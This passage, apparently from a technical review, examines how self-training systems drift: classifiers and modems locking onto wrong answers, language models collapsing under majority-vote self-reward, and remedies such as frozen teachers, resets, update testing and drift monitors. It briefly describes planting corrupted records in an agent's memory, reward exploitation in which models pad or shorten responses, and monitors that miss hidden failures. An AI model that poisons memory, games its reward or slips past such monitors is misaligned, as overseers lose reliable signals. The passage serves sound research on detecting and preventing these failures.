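Lin and colleagues argue that weight updates are hard to inspect and control, whereas a developer can log every change to stored items and restore earlier versions. Errors in memory are also easier to trace. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted wrong values in an agent's memory, and the agent cited the corrupted record in 97% of its wrong answers. The planted errors raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images supported the right answer.

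Removing one bad entry from an agent's memory can help with many tasks. Zhang and colleagues deleted a stored procedure that had led a shopping agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything, and the agent's success rate rose. That one procedure could affect every task that retrieved it, while a change in weights usually needs many small updates.

Deletion works best before an error has spread. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that correcting the memory did more to stop an error from spreading through a conversation than correcting the affected questions and feedback. Correcting both almost eliminated the spread. But in the safety experiments by Zhao and colleagues, each record described a harmless task, so there was no obviously bad entry to delete.

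## Why do some systems collapse while others settle on a stable wrong answer?

A customer-service agent that keeps relearning a bad refund lesson and a language model that answers 0 to every question are both stuck, but only the agent still responds to what it is asked. The same update rule can produce either outcome, depending on how much information the inputs carry, where the system starts and how its errors combine. A loop with a single changing number can demonstrate most of this.

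### A loop with one changing number

Suppose that two classes are equally common. Class 0 produces numbers from a bell curve centred on −u, and class 1 from one centred on +u, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier knows both curves but has to estimate q, the share of inputs that belong to class 1. Each round has three steps:

1. The classifier assigns a number to class 1 if it lies above the threshold t = ln((1 − q) / q) / (2u).
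2. It counts the share of numbers that it assigned to class 1.
3. That share becomes the new q.

If q is one half, the threshold is 0, midway between the classes. A lower q raises the threshold, because a class that seems rare needs stronger evidence. With unlimited data, one round gives

new q = ½ × [Φ(u − t) + Φ(−u − t)],

where Φ(x) is the chance that a number from a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x.

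A fixed point is a value that the update leaves unchanged. This loop always has fixed points at 0, ½ and 1. At q = 0 the threshold is infinitely high, so the classifier assigns nothing to class 1 and q stays at 0. The values 0 and 1 are absorbing states, which the loop can't leave even when random variation disturbs the counts. A fixed point is stable if nearby values move towards it, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting values that end up there.

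To see when ½ is stable, lower q from ½ by a small amount d. The threshold rises by 2d/u. The density of inputs at the midpoint is φ(u), the height of the standard bell curve at u, so the share assigned to class 1 falls by

(2φ(u) / u) × d.

The error shrinks from round to round if 2φ(u) is less than u, which holds for u above about 0.65. Below that, it grows.

| Round | u = 0.6, start at 0.40 | u = 1, start at 0.10 | u = 1, start at 0.0001 |
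|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.239 | 0.00008 |
| 2 | 0.376 | 0.360 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.329 | 0.484 | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.203 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.014 | 0.500 | 0 |

At u = 0.6 the decline looks harmless for several rounds and then speeds up. At u = 1 the loop repairs a large error by itself, but a start close enough to zero still ends in collapse. The basin of zero never disappears. It only gets smaller as the classes move apart:

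| u | Best possible accuracy | Factor applied to a small error at ½ | Starting shares that fall to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 72.6% | 1.11 | All below 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 75.8% | 0.89 | Below about 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 78.8% | 0.72 | Below about 0.011 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 0.48 | Below about 0.00013 |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 0.17 | Below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

When the classes overlap heavily, an input provides little information about its class, so the label depends mostly on the classifier's earlier estimate. That estimate hardly matters when the classes are far apart, because the input then determines the label.

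Small samples can also cause collapse. If each round used only ten numbers, a classifier starting at q = ½ would give all ten the same label about once in 500 rounds, and it would then never recover, however well separated the classes were. In *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, Davisson and Schwartz (1970) studied a version for signal receivers in which q is the share among all past decisions, so each new decision matters less than the last. They proved that the estimate still has some chance of going to 0 or 1. This is certain below a critical signal-to-noise ratio, which corresponds to u here, but quite improbable at even moderate ratios.

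Feedback can also remove an initial error. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) analyses a classifier that relies partly on a misleading feature. Given unlimited data and the proof's other assumptions, each step of self-training multiplies the weight on that feature by a factor below one, which moves the classifier toward the useful solution.

### A stable share that is wrong

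The loop above settles on the true share only because the two classes are equally common. Kazakos (1974), in *Optimal Design of an Unsupervised Adaptive Classifier with Unknown Priors*, points out that the fixed point is generally not the true share.

Suppose u = 1 and class 1 makes up 30% of the inputs. Even if q starts at exactly 30%, the classifier wrongly labels 8.5% of all inputs as class 0 and 5.4% as class 1, so it assigns only 26.9% to class 1. The next rounds give 25.4% and 24.7%, and q settles at 23.9%. It settles at the same value if it starts at 50%.

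| | With the true share | After the loop settles |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of class 1 | 30.0% | 23.9% |
| Members of class 1 found | 71.8% | 66.3% |
| Members of class 0 wrongly added | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 86.1% | 85.9% |

This is a stable wrong answer, and it still contains what is needed to correct it. A classifier that finds 66.3% of class 1 and wrongly adds 5.7% of class 0 can work backwards from the share it assigned:

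(23.9 − 5.7) / (66.3 − 5.7) = 30%.

Kazakos builds this comparison into every update and proves that the estimate then converges to the true share. *An improved decision-directed detector* (Kazakos and Davisson, 1980) gives improved versions for more than two classes. The correction requires exact outside knowledge of both bell curves. It also fails at the absorbing state, q = 0, where the classifier labels no cases of either class as class 1 and the calculation becomes 0/0. Kazakos avoids this by assuming known limits for the true share and keeping the estimate inside them.

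### Modems that locked onto the wrong setting

Communications engineers encountered stable wrong answers decades before researchers rewarded language models for agreeing with themselves. A telephone line distorts data signals, and a modem corrects them with an equaliser, a filter with adjustable weights. An earlier design described in *Techniques for Adaptive Equalization of Digital Communication Systems* (1966) set the weights with test pulses before transmission and then left them fixed. Later networks couldn't always send a known training signal. *Analysis of Decision-Directed Equalizer Convergence* (1980) describes the natural alternative as treating the receiver's own decisions as the known data. It warns that these decisions may be unreliable, so the weights may not reach their correct settings.

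A receiver with a single adjustable weight can settle on a stable wrong answer. Suppose the sender transmits +1 or −1 and the line delivers it unchanged. The receiver multiplies each value by a weight w, decides on +1 or −1 from the sign of the result, and moves w halfway to the value that would have matched its decision exactly. The correct weight is +1, but if w starts at −0.2, it moves to −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9 and approaches −1. At −1, the receiver gets every symbol wrong, while its error measured against its own decisions is zero. It has still lost no information, and a single known symbol would reveal the mistake.

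Real equalisers have many weights and more ways to go wrong. *On the Convergence of Blind Channel Equalization* distinguishes two causes of stable wrong settings. One is the filter's limited length, which affects every method that works without a training signal. The other is the learning rule, which gives equalisers that train on their own decisions stable wrong settings even when the filter is infinitely long. Farrow's patent *Technique for decision-directed equalizer train/retrain*, filed in 1984, proposed skipping the update whenever the output falls in an uncertain zone.

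These settings are not necessarily permanent, but Kennedy, Pulford and colleagues (1989), in *When Has a Decision-Directed Equalizer Converged?*, write that equalisers can stay locked onto them "for long periods". They also give a test that needs only the receiver's decisions. If the sender's symbols are random and independent, a correct equaliser produces uncorrelated decisions, while one that scrambles the symbols produces correlated decisions. The test requires knowing in advance that the symbols are independent, and it can't detect a plain swap of +1 and −1, which leaves the correlations unchanged.

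### When do separate mistakes merge into one?

A language model rewarded for matching the majority vote among its own answers may become certain of a separate answer to each question, some of them wrong, or it may collapse and give one answer to everything. The number of training questions seems to matter. When He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates, it stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more.

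They then picked 32 questions on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the model had settled on a wrong majority answer to every question and had become increasingly sure of those answers. Its results on two separate sets of competition problems still improved.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model with two possible answers, A and B. Each question has some weights of its own, and all questions share one more weight that moves every answer in the same direction. If a question gives its preferred answer with probability p and each vote counts three responses, the average pull of training towards that answer is

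p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The pull is zero at 50%, peaks at about 79% and falls back to zero at 100%. Suppose the system prefers A on one question and B on another, each at 62%, and a chance nudge moves the shared weight towards A. The preference for A rises to 65% and pulls harder, at 0.068, while the preference for B drops to 59% and pulls less, at 0.044, so the shared weight moves further towards A. If both preferences start at 90%, the same kind of nudge moves them to about 92% and 88%. The preference for B now pulls harder, at 0.080 against 0.062, and the nudge dies out.

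The outcome is a race. Each question's own weights receive only their share of the training, so with more questions each one takes longer to become certain. The shared weight collects the pull of all of them and loses no speed. Collapse therefore sets in above a critical number of questions, roughly

2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096 / starting pull)),

where λ is the strength of the shared weight's effect. With λ = 0.1 and a start at 62%, this gives about 500 questions, and Ding's simulations gave 536. Near that number, runs with identical settings went either way, depending on chance in the early rounds. Questions that started above 79% never collapsed, however many there were.

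Ding also trained small Transformer networks to judge which half of six digits had the larger sum. A version designed so that updates could not push all its answers together never collapsed, but collapse returned when Ding added such a push back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not yet show that the theory can reliably warn of collapse. Predictions from the starting network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one network that the theory rated safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

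Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study the same kind of training for a single question, with an added pull of strength c towards giving all answers equally often. For ten possible answers and a reward based on agreement between pairs of responses, they prove that only near-certainty in one answer is stable if c is below 0.10, and only an even spread is stable if c is above 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on how common each answer is at the start. For example, if the other nine answers are equally common, c must exceed 0.18 to stop a leading answer that starts at 20% from taking over, and 0.27 if it starts at 40%.

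A pull that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one, but it can keep the right answer from disappearing. Hwang and Hwang tested a bonus for rare answers on 128 maths problems. After training with the bonus, 71% of problems had at least one right answer among 32 responses, compared with 56% without it. But single responses were right less often (36.5% compared with 48.1%).

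### What survives each failure

The loops in the earlier sections end in four main ways, which differ in how much they leave to repair.

| Outcome | What survives | Recovery without outside evidence | What average accuracy can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class or answer for everything | Sometimes internal knowledge, but not in the answers | Only by restoring a saved state | Total failure on the rarer classes |
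| Loss of variety | Common cases | No | Missing rare cases |
| A separate wrong majority for each question | Differences between questions, and some right answers among the samples | Sometimes, through training on other questions | Questions that have become permanently wrong |
| A self-confirming allocation | Accurate records of the options it chose | No | Everything about the options it neglected |

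Hoang and colleagues describe a collapsed classifier as irrecoverable unless someone resets all its weights. Its overall accuracy can still be high if most examples belong to one class. For example, when 5% of payments are fraudulent, a filter that approves every payment is right 95% of the time.

A system that loses variety can end in any of many absorbing states, rather than a few, and which one it reaches depends on chance. In Borkar's setting, a model refitted each round to a fixed number of its own samples reaches one of these states after a finite number of rounds. Self-training can also erase weak patterns more predictably. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026), a pattern of strength s keeps a fraction s / (s + τ) of its remaining weight in each round, where τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a pattern of strength 99 keeps 99% per round and one of strength 1 keeps half. The first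 rounds can still help because noise shrinks too.

A wrong majority is the easiest of the four to reverse, because training on other questions can correct it, as in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

Some self-confirming allocations are more stable than others. In the hypothetical hospital that withholds a treatment, the prediction of death confirms itself, and nearby predictions move toward it as the system updates. In the patrol model with equal crime rates, every division of patrols is a fixed point, but none draws nearby divisions toward it. The division settles only because each new record changes the totals less than the one before. In both cases, someone could get the missing evidence, but only by treating the excluded patients or visiting the neglected area.

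### Which is worse in use?

Collapse does more damage per decision, but it is easier to notice. Suppose the classifier with a true class 1 share of 30% makes 10,000 decisions a day. If it collapses and assigns everything to class 0, it makes about 1,600 more mistakes a day than it would with the true share. If it settles on the stable wrong share, it makes only 23 more a day, but after ten weeks these add up to more than one full day of collapse.

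Even the figure of 23 is misleading, because it combines two changes that nearly cancel. Each day, the settled classifier misses about 164 more members of class 1 and wrongly assigns about 141 fewer members of class 0 to class 1. If class 1 is a disease, the important number is the roughly 164 extra missed cases.

Collapse is worse when the harm from a single bad day can't be undone. A stable wrong answer is probably worse when nobody checks individual outcomes, because the system gives the same answer when asked again, its confidence is high, and its own measure of error may be zero, as in the modem.

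Preventing the visible failure can produce the hidden one. Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across all questions, and the Transformer networks stopped giving the same answer to every question, but their accuracy still fell to chance. They had become confident in an even mix of answers that followed some pattern in their own features and were unrelated to the digits. A monitor that counted how often each answer appeared would have missed the failure.

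## What keeps a self-updating system stable?

A reward for balanced answers, like Ding's, doesn't indicate which answers are right. Engineers have three better-tested remedies: tie the system to an anchor such as the source model, reset some or all of it to an earlier state, or supply fresh ground truth.

### Averaged, frozen and adjustable anchors

The averaged teacher in CoTTA anchors the system only weakly to the source model, because the source model's share of the teacher falls to βⁿ after n updates. That share halves every 693 updates at β = 0.999 and every 6,931 updates at β = 0.9999. Raising β slows this decline, but only β = 1, which freezes the teacher, prevents it.

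Sójka and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher over 20 passes through ImageNet-C. In consistency training, the student learns to match the predictions the teacher makes from an altered copy of the image. In contrastive training, the student learns similar internal representations for two altered copies of one image and different ones for different images.

| Training method | No adaptation | Averaged teacher | Frozen teacher |
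|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.0% | 7.9% | 31.3% |
| Contrastive | 18.0% | 22.1% | 36.9% |

The frozen teacher still mislabels many images, but its labels don't get worse, because the student's mistakes never reach it. With contrastive training, the student became clearly more accurate than its teacher. Sójka and colleagues then froze the teacher in four published methods, each tested on five image collections at two batch sizes. Accuracy ended at least one percentage point below the source model in 21 of the 40 tests with averaged teachers, and in three of the 40 with frozen teachers.

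Freezing the teacher lowers accuracy where the averaged teacher is still working well. Over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, the full CoTTA method got 52.8% of images right with its usual teacher, 45.0% when the teacher was frozen after the first pass, and 35.4% when it was frozen from the start. But on a collection of drawings, paintings and other pictures, freezing after the first pass did seven points worse than freezing from the start, so it isn't obvious when to freeze the teacher.

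A fixed anchor also preserves the source model's flaws. When Sójka and colleagues damaged the source model with random noise, most methods became less accurate, including many with frozen teachers. Freezing the teacher stabilizes the labels but not the student that trains on them. At ten times the usual learning rate, one method with a frozen teacher fell to 4.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C.

PeTTA, the method that Hoang and colleagues proposed, tightens the anchor only when the classifier has moved away from its starting point. For each class, it keeps a running average of the internal features of images that the classifier assigns to that class, and compares this with the average from the source data. For a single feature, the measure is

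drift = 1 − exp(−(shift / standard deviation)²).

PeTTA's measure of drift is 0 when the average hasn't moved, 0.22 after a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.63 after one and 0.98 after two. In the two-cluster model, the centre of class 0 has moved by exactly one standard deviation when class 1 disappears. As drift grows, PeTTA increases the penalty for leaving the source weights and slows the teacher's updates. It needs a small unlabelled sample of the source data. Because it measures distance rather than accuracy, it can hold back useful changes as well as harmful ones.

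Independent tests of PeTTA have produced conflicting results. On the benchmark of continually changing damage, Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4% accuracy, below the source model's 16.8%. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reports an average of 22.6% over nine sequences of the same difficulty, against 16.9% for the source model. Differences in the sequences or settings may explain the gap, but an adjustable anchor evidently doesn't guarantee stability.

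CoTTA's second safeguard resets each of the student's weights to its source value with a small probability at every update. Raising that probability from 0.1% to 10% improved accuracy over 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C from 56.0% to 73.1%. On ImageNet-C, the same change lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 29.0%.

### When should a system start again?

RDumb, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2023, restores all of the classifier's weights to their source values after every 1,000 updates, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In long tests by Sójka and colleagues, this crude method had the highest average accuracy of all the methods at the standard batch size, 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for the best method with a frozen teacher. With smaller batches, that frozen-teacher method was more accurate.

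Each reset also discards what the classifier has learned. On a very hard sequence of changing damage, about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 percentage points on average. After a drop, the classifier took an average of 214 updates to recover, about a fifth of the interval between resets.

The method in *When and Where to Reset* chooses both the moment and the extent of each reset. It averages the classifier's raw scores over a batch, turns them into one probability p for each class, and calculates

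concentration = Σ p ln p.

With 1,000 classes, concentration runs from −6.9, when the probabilities are even, to 0, when one class has all the probability. The method triggers a reset when concentration rises above its own running average. The size of the excess then determines how much of the network to restore:

share of layers = minimum share + k × (concentration − running average),

where k is a fixed constant. The reset begins with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to start. In a network with 15 layers, a share of 50% restores the last eight. A separate penalty pulls the weights that mattered most under earlier conditions back towards their past averages, so that the classifier regains some of what it lost.

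The researchers added both kinds of reset to two existing methods, ETA and ROID. On the hardest sequences, where the source model was right only 1.3% of the time, the accuracies were:

| Method | No added resets | Full reset every 1,000 updates | Chosen partial resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.3% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 12.5% | 15.4% | 22.2% |

About 38% of the chosen resets still lowered accuracy, but by only 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 updates. Choosing which layers to reset mattered at least as much as choosing when to reset them. In a smaller test with ROID, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 16.0% when every reset covered the whole network, and to 17.2% when resets came at fixed intervals. The researchers picked the method's settings on a small part of this hard benchmark, which may have inflated the results there. On easier sequences, the method beat plain ROID by about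 two points.

Resets also work on language models, with a similar tradeoff. In the 128K-token streams, where training on its own text damages a model, Luo and colleagues restored the smallest model's starting weights after every eight chunks, which removed 94% of the harm. But on streams of real text, the same schedule kept only 44% of the benefit of learning. Resetting every 32 chunks removed only 36% of the harm.

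Shrinking every update is a gentler alternative, but it offers a worse exchange:

| Treatment | Harm left on generated text | Benefit kept on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Reset every 8 chunks | 6% | 44% |
| Updates at one sixteenth of normal size | 32% | 45% |
| Updates at half of normal size | 87% | 88% |

The reset and the smaller updates were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison is approximate. Both treatments affect useful and harmful updates alike. The reset restored only the weights, so the model's recent text stayed in its attention window. Wang, Hao and colleagues used the same kind of reset in their household tests by discarding the agent's add-on after each task, so the agent started each task without what it had learned in the previous one.

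### How often does real evidence have to arrive?

Luo and colleagues also replaced some of the 105 generated chunks in each stream with real text from the book. The model kept every update, whether it came from real or generated text.

| Real chunks | Spacing | Longest run of the model's own chunks | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 105 | 100% |
| 5 | Even | 17 | 87% |
| 11 | Even | 8 | 37% |
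| 21 | Even | 4 | 7% |
| 33 | Even | 3 | 6% |
| 33 | Bunched | 12 | 60% |

The harm tracks the length of the longest run without real text more closely than the total amount of real text. Eleven evenly spaced chunks of real text did better than 33 bunched ones. The two streams with 33 real chunks gained almost the same benefit from learning on them, 0.105 and 0.104 nats, so the bunched text was about as useful in itself but came too late to interrupt the loop. Research on generative models retrained from one generation to the next has focused on the share of real data, but within a single stream the timing can matter more.

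Part of the benefit comes from just reading real text, without learning from it. In another experiment, the model read a real chunk at every eighth position but didn't update its weights on it, and 48% of the harm remained. Having real text in the attention window probably makes the model's next passage less repetitive, so the following update has better text to learn from.

### Testing an update before keeping it

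Real text can also serve as a test. The rule that Luo and colleagues call Settlement holds each update back until it has passed one:

1. The model computes an update from a chunk but doesn't apply it permanently.
2. When real text arrives, the program measures the model's loss on it with and without the update. If none arrives, it uses real text saved from earlier.
3. The program keeps the update if the loss is no higher with it, and discards it otherwise.
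4. It tests the next update on top of those it has already kept.

Without the rule, training on generated text added 3.18 nats of loss for the model with 125 million weights and 1.26 for the one with 760 million in these tests. With it, the differences were 0.07 and −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. This was mostly because the program rejected nearly all updates from the models' own text, keeping only 22 of 936 for the smaller model and 18 of 312 for the larger one. But on a stream of real text it kept 89 of 113 updates, and the model improved slightly more than one that kept them all.

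The fourth step was essential. In one version, the program tested 113 updates from real text separately against the same starting weights. Every one passed, but adding them all together made the model 1.09 nats worse. To see how this can happen, suppose a single weight's best value is 1 above its current value, and three updates each raise it by 0.9. Each update alone brings the weight to within 0.1 of its best value, but all three together overshoot it by 1.7.

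If a system has labels showing which text the model wrote, it can discard every update from that text. With accurate labels, this rule gave a slightly lower loss than Settlement (3.807 nats compared with 3.820). When 39% of the labels were wrong, the rule's loss rose to 3.858, while Settlement's rose only to 3.822. The rule also doesn't help an agent that learns only from its own actions, because it would discard all of the agent's updates.

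Luo and colleagues therefore adapted Settlement to agents by testing updates on tasks instead of text. In the online shopping test, the program collected updates in a temporary copy of Qwen3-4B. After every 25 shopping sessions, it compared the copy with the current model on ten test sessions and kept the copy only if its average score was higher. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.8-27B and its updated copy attempted the same 20 household tasks, and the copy had to complete more of them to be kept.

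| Share of tasks fully completed | No updates | All updates kept | Settlement | Batches of updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 16.0% | 10.5% | 18.5% | 10 of 180 |
| Unfamiliar household tasks, updates × 8 | 86.8% | 27.6% | 91.0% | 12 of 36 |
| Unfamiliar household tasks, updates × 16 | 86.8% | 18.7% | 90.0% | 7 of 36 |

Settlement clearly prevented the severe failures, but it is less certain whether it made the agents better than they were without learning. Success across all 274 household tasks, familiar and unfamiliar, averaged 83% to 84% with Settlement and 82% without updates, in only three runs each. In the shopping test, the sessions used to select updates may also have overlapped with those used for the final score.

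A comparison on 20 tasks is good at catching a ruined model but poor at finding a slightly better one. If both versions can complete 87% of tasks, the copy will win by luck up to about 40% of the time. The testing also requires many attempts. Supervising an agent through 274 tasks took 480 test attempts, because each run had 12 decisions and each version made 20 attempts per decision.

### Checking the votes with a program

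Majority-vote reward fails when a model's most common answer is wrong. More votes from the same model can't reveal the mistake, but running a computer program sometimes can. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each response's reasoning into a short Python program and run it. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, that response counts as several votes instead of one.

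Suppose six of ten responses answer 12 and four answer 15, and the check confirms only those four. If a confirmed response counts as two votes, 15 wins eight to six. Unconfirmed responses still count as one vote each, so an unconfirmed answer can still win if its majority is large enough.

Averaged over three sets of maths problems, accuracy was 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points higher after training on checked votes than after training on ordinary votes in all five models tested. The benefit was larger on hard problems, where majorities are more often wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 7.7% of the 2024 AIME competition right before training, 15.8% after training on ordinary votes and 20.8% after training on checked votes. On the easier MATH-500, checking added only 1.6 points to the 73.0% it scored after training on ordinary votes.

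### Which answers are worth buying?

Some questions have no automatic check, but a developer can pay people to answer a few of them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which answers to buy if the budget covers only 20% of the training questions. They valued a true answer by how much it would change the training signal. For each question, they computed one list of rewards based on the vote and another based on the truth, rescaled each to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and measured the distance between them.

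Take a question with eight responses, five of which agree:

- If the five are right, the true answer changes nothing and its value is 0.
- If all eight responses are wrong, the true answer cancels a misleading reward but leaves nothing to reinforce. Its value is about 2.8.
- If the five are wrong but two others are right, the true answer moves the reward from the wrong responses to the right ones. Its value is about 5.3.

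The most valuable answers to obtain are therefore those to questions that the model sometimes gets right but usually gets wrong. An answer's value can't be calculated without already having the answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers. The first uses the model's internal signals, the spread of its answers and their length to estimate whether the vote is right. The program trains the model on the votes rated most likely to be right. The second classifier estimates how valuable a true answer would be for each remaining question. The program obtains the answers with the highest estimated value and drops the other questions from training.

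The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition problems for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Answers used in training | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers for a chosen 20%, some votes, the rest dropped | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
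| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Getting true answers for a random fifth of the questions barely helped, because the model still learned from wrong votes on the rest. Training on that fifth alone worked better than including the votes. Even when the true answers were chosen with perfect knowledge of which were most valuable, the 4-billion-weight model reached only 35.0% if the program kept all the other votes. Much of the improvement seems to come from dropping doubtful votes, which requires no true answers.

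### What if the check is wrong?

Each of these checks can be wrong. Python does the arithmetic correctly, but a language model writes the program from the response being checked. If that response is based on a misreading of the question, the program may repeat the misreading and confirm the wrong answer.

The voting rule shows how many such mistakes it can absorb. Let q be the share of responses with the right answer and r the share with the leading wrong answer. The check confirms a fraction a of the right responses and b of the wrong ones, and a confirmed response counts as w votes. With many responses, the right answer wins if

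q × (1 + (w − 1) × a) > r × (1 + (w − 1) × b).

Suppose 30% of responses are right, 40% share the same wrong answer, a is 90% and w is 5. The right answer then wins as long as the check confirms fewer than about 61% of those wrong responses. A check that made unrelated mistakes would rarely confirm that many on one question. But responses that share a misreading can all pass, which gives the wrong answer a larger lead than it had in the plain vote.

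Systematic errors do the same damage in other checks, as Wilson and colleagues showed with reward flips based on length. Xiong and colleagues found that an agent also got worse when a language model's scores determined which memories to delete. The classifiers that choose which answers to buy are also vulnerable, since they judge a model's reliability partly from its own internal signals. If those signals look reliable when the model is wrong, its bad votes could stay in training.

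A check can also accurately measure the wrong thing. Settlement's test on book text protects the model's ability to predict similar text, but an update could pass it and still make the model worse at code or conversation. In the shopping experiment, the program selected updates by average score, which counts partial matches. On the final test, the agent that kept every update had the highest average score, 0.44 compared with 0.38 for Settlement, but fully met the fewest requests. If the program had compared these two finished agents by average score, it would have chosen the one that fully met fewer requests.

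## Can harmful drift be detected before it does damage?

Sometimes, but not by watching how confident a system is, because the feedback loop can raise its confidence even when its answers are wrong.

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a classifier's average confidence estimates its accuracy. With TENT running on the 15 kinds of damage in CIFAR-100-C, the estimate was off by 58 percentage points on average, even after a standard correction that makes the probabilities less extreme. With EATA, it was off by 77 points.

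Agreement between successive versions was an even worse guide, because two versions one update apart share nearly all their mistakes. When EATA failed on the same images, each version agreed with the one before it at least 94% of the time on average, even though at most 6% of the predictions were right.

### Signals that need no labels

A classifier's predictions become less varied when it starts to merge classes, so a drop in variety is often the clearest sign of a degenerate collapse. But variety also drops when the inputs become less varied, as they would for a camera in a deer park. And it can stay high during a serious failure, as in Ding's networks, whose answers stayed evenly balanced while their accuracy fell to chance.

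Measuring variety can also help screen text before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) combines word variety, the loss of rare phrases and differences in how predictable each document is to three small language models. In small-scale tests, a simple threshold gave four times as many false alarms as intended. Setting the threshold on a separate set of clean documents and using a more stable statistical estimate brought the rate close to the target.

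Distance from the source model, which PeTTA uses to adjust its anchor, shows how much a system has changed but not whether it has improved. He and colleagues measured how far a language model's responses had moved after 600 updates of majority-vote training. The KL distance was 0.057 for a model that trained on 32 questions and stayed stable, and about twice that for one that trained on 512 and collapsed, which leaves a narrow margin for setting an alarm. In the long text streams, distance would have been misleading, because the model that learned from real text moved furthest and improved.

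Repetition rises as a language model's writing degenerates, but the normal level differs between models. In the streams that Luo and colleagues studied, about 99% of four-token sequences were repeats when the smallest model kept its updates, compared with 2% when it discarded them. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 99% and 83%. An alarm set at 50% would have worked for the smallest model, but it would have gone off constantly for Qwen3-4B, even when that model discarded its updates.

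Concentration of votes is a similarly unreliable warning sign. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 questions, and its votes soon became almost unanimous, yet it kept earning high rewards when they scored it against the true answers. A sudden jump in self-reward, like the one in the DAPO collapse, is a stronger warning sign, but accuracy is already falling by the time it appears.

The warning sign also depends on what the reward favours. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for the total probability of its response, the responses became too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average entropy, the model padded its responses with repetitive text. Someone monitoring response length to catch the first failure could mistake the second for more thorough reasoning.

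### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Disagreement between separately trained copies is more informative, because their mistakes are less likely to match. Suppose that 80% of the copies call an image a deer and 20% call it a horse. Two copies picked at random disagree with a probability of

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

If such images really are deer 80% of the time and horses 20% of the time, a randomly picked copy is also wrong 32% of the time. The rate of disagreement then equals the error rate, so researchers can estimate the error rate without knowing the right answers. This method, like the agreement method tested on NELL's categories, fails if the copies make the same mistakes.

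Training many copies is expensive, so Lee and colleagues imitate them with one network. Their method, AETTA, switches off random parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and counts how often the prediction changes over ten tries. It then corrects for overconfidence:

estimated error = share of changed predictions × (variety / maximum variety)⁻³.

Variety here is the entropy of the average prediction across a batch. With ten classes, suppose dropout changes 20% of the predictions. If the predictions cover all ten classes evenly, the estimated error is 20%. If they cover only five evenly, variety falls to 70% of its maximum and the estimated error rises to 59%.

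The correction assumes that the true classes are balanced. If only five kinds of object appear on camera, the calculation raises a false alarm. The correction also has no effect if dropout never changes a prediction, since any multiple of zero is zero.

AETTA was much more accurate than the simpler estimates. The table gives each estimate's average error, in percentage points, across six adaptation methods run through all 15 kinds of damage.

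| Basis of the accuracy estimate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| Accuracy on 1,000 labelled source images | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
| Agreement with the previous version | 23.9 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

Lee and colleagues also tried real, separately trained copies on CIFAR-100-C. Using the copies' disagreement gave an average error of 8.2 points. When TENT was failing, the error was 14.5 points, compared with 5.9 for AETTA. AETTA was less reliable elsewhere, with its error reaching 19 points with one method on ImageNet-C and 37 points with the same method on a larger network that adapted to one kind of damage at a time.

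Each batch had only 64 images, so the measured accuracy would vary by several points by chance. A single batch could therefore show a collapse in accuracy, but not reliably a five-point fall.

The accuracy estimates were still good enough to trigger useful resets. Lee and colleagues restored the source model whenever the last five estimates were lower than the five before, or when estimated accuracy fell below a fixed floor. The resets raised TENT's accuracy by 37 points and EATA's by 49, but lowered accuracy by five to six points for each of three methods that had been working well.

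### Limiting false alarms

Frequent checks make false alarms hard to avoid. If an engineer runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, address this with sequential testing, which uses error margins wide enough to hold at every check. Their monitor raises an alarm when

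lower bound on the average error so far > upper bound on the source error + tolerance.

In most of their tests, the tolerance was five percentage points and the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

To work without labels, the monitor flags predictions whose uncertainty is above a threshold. By simple counting,

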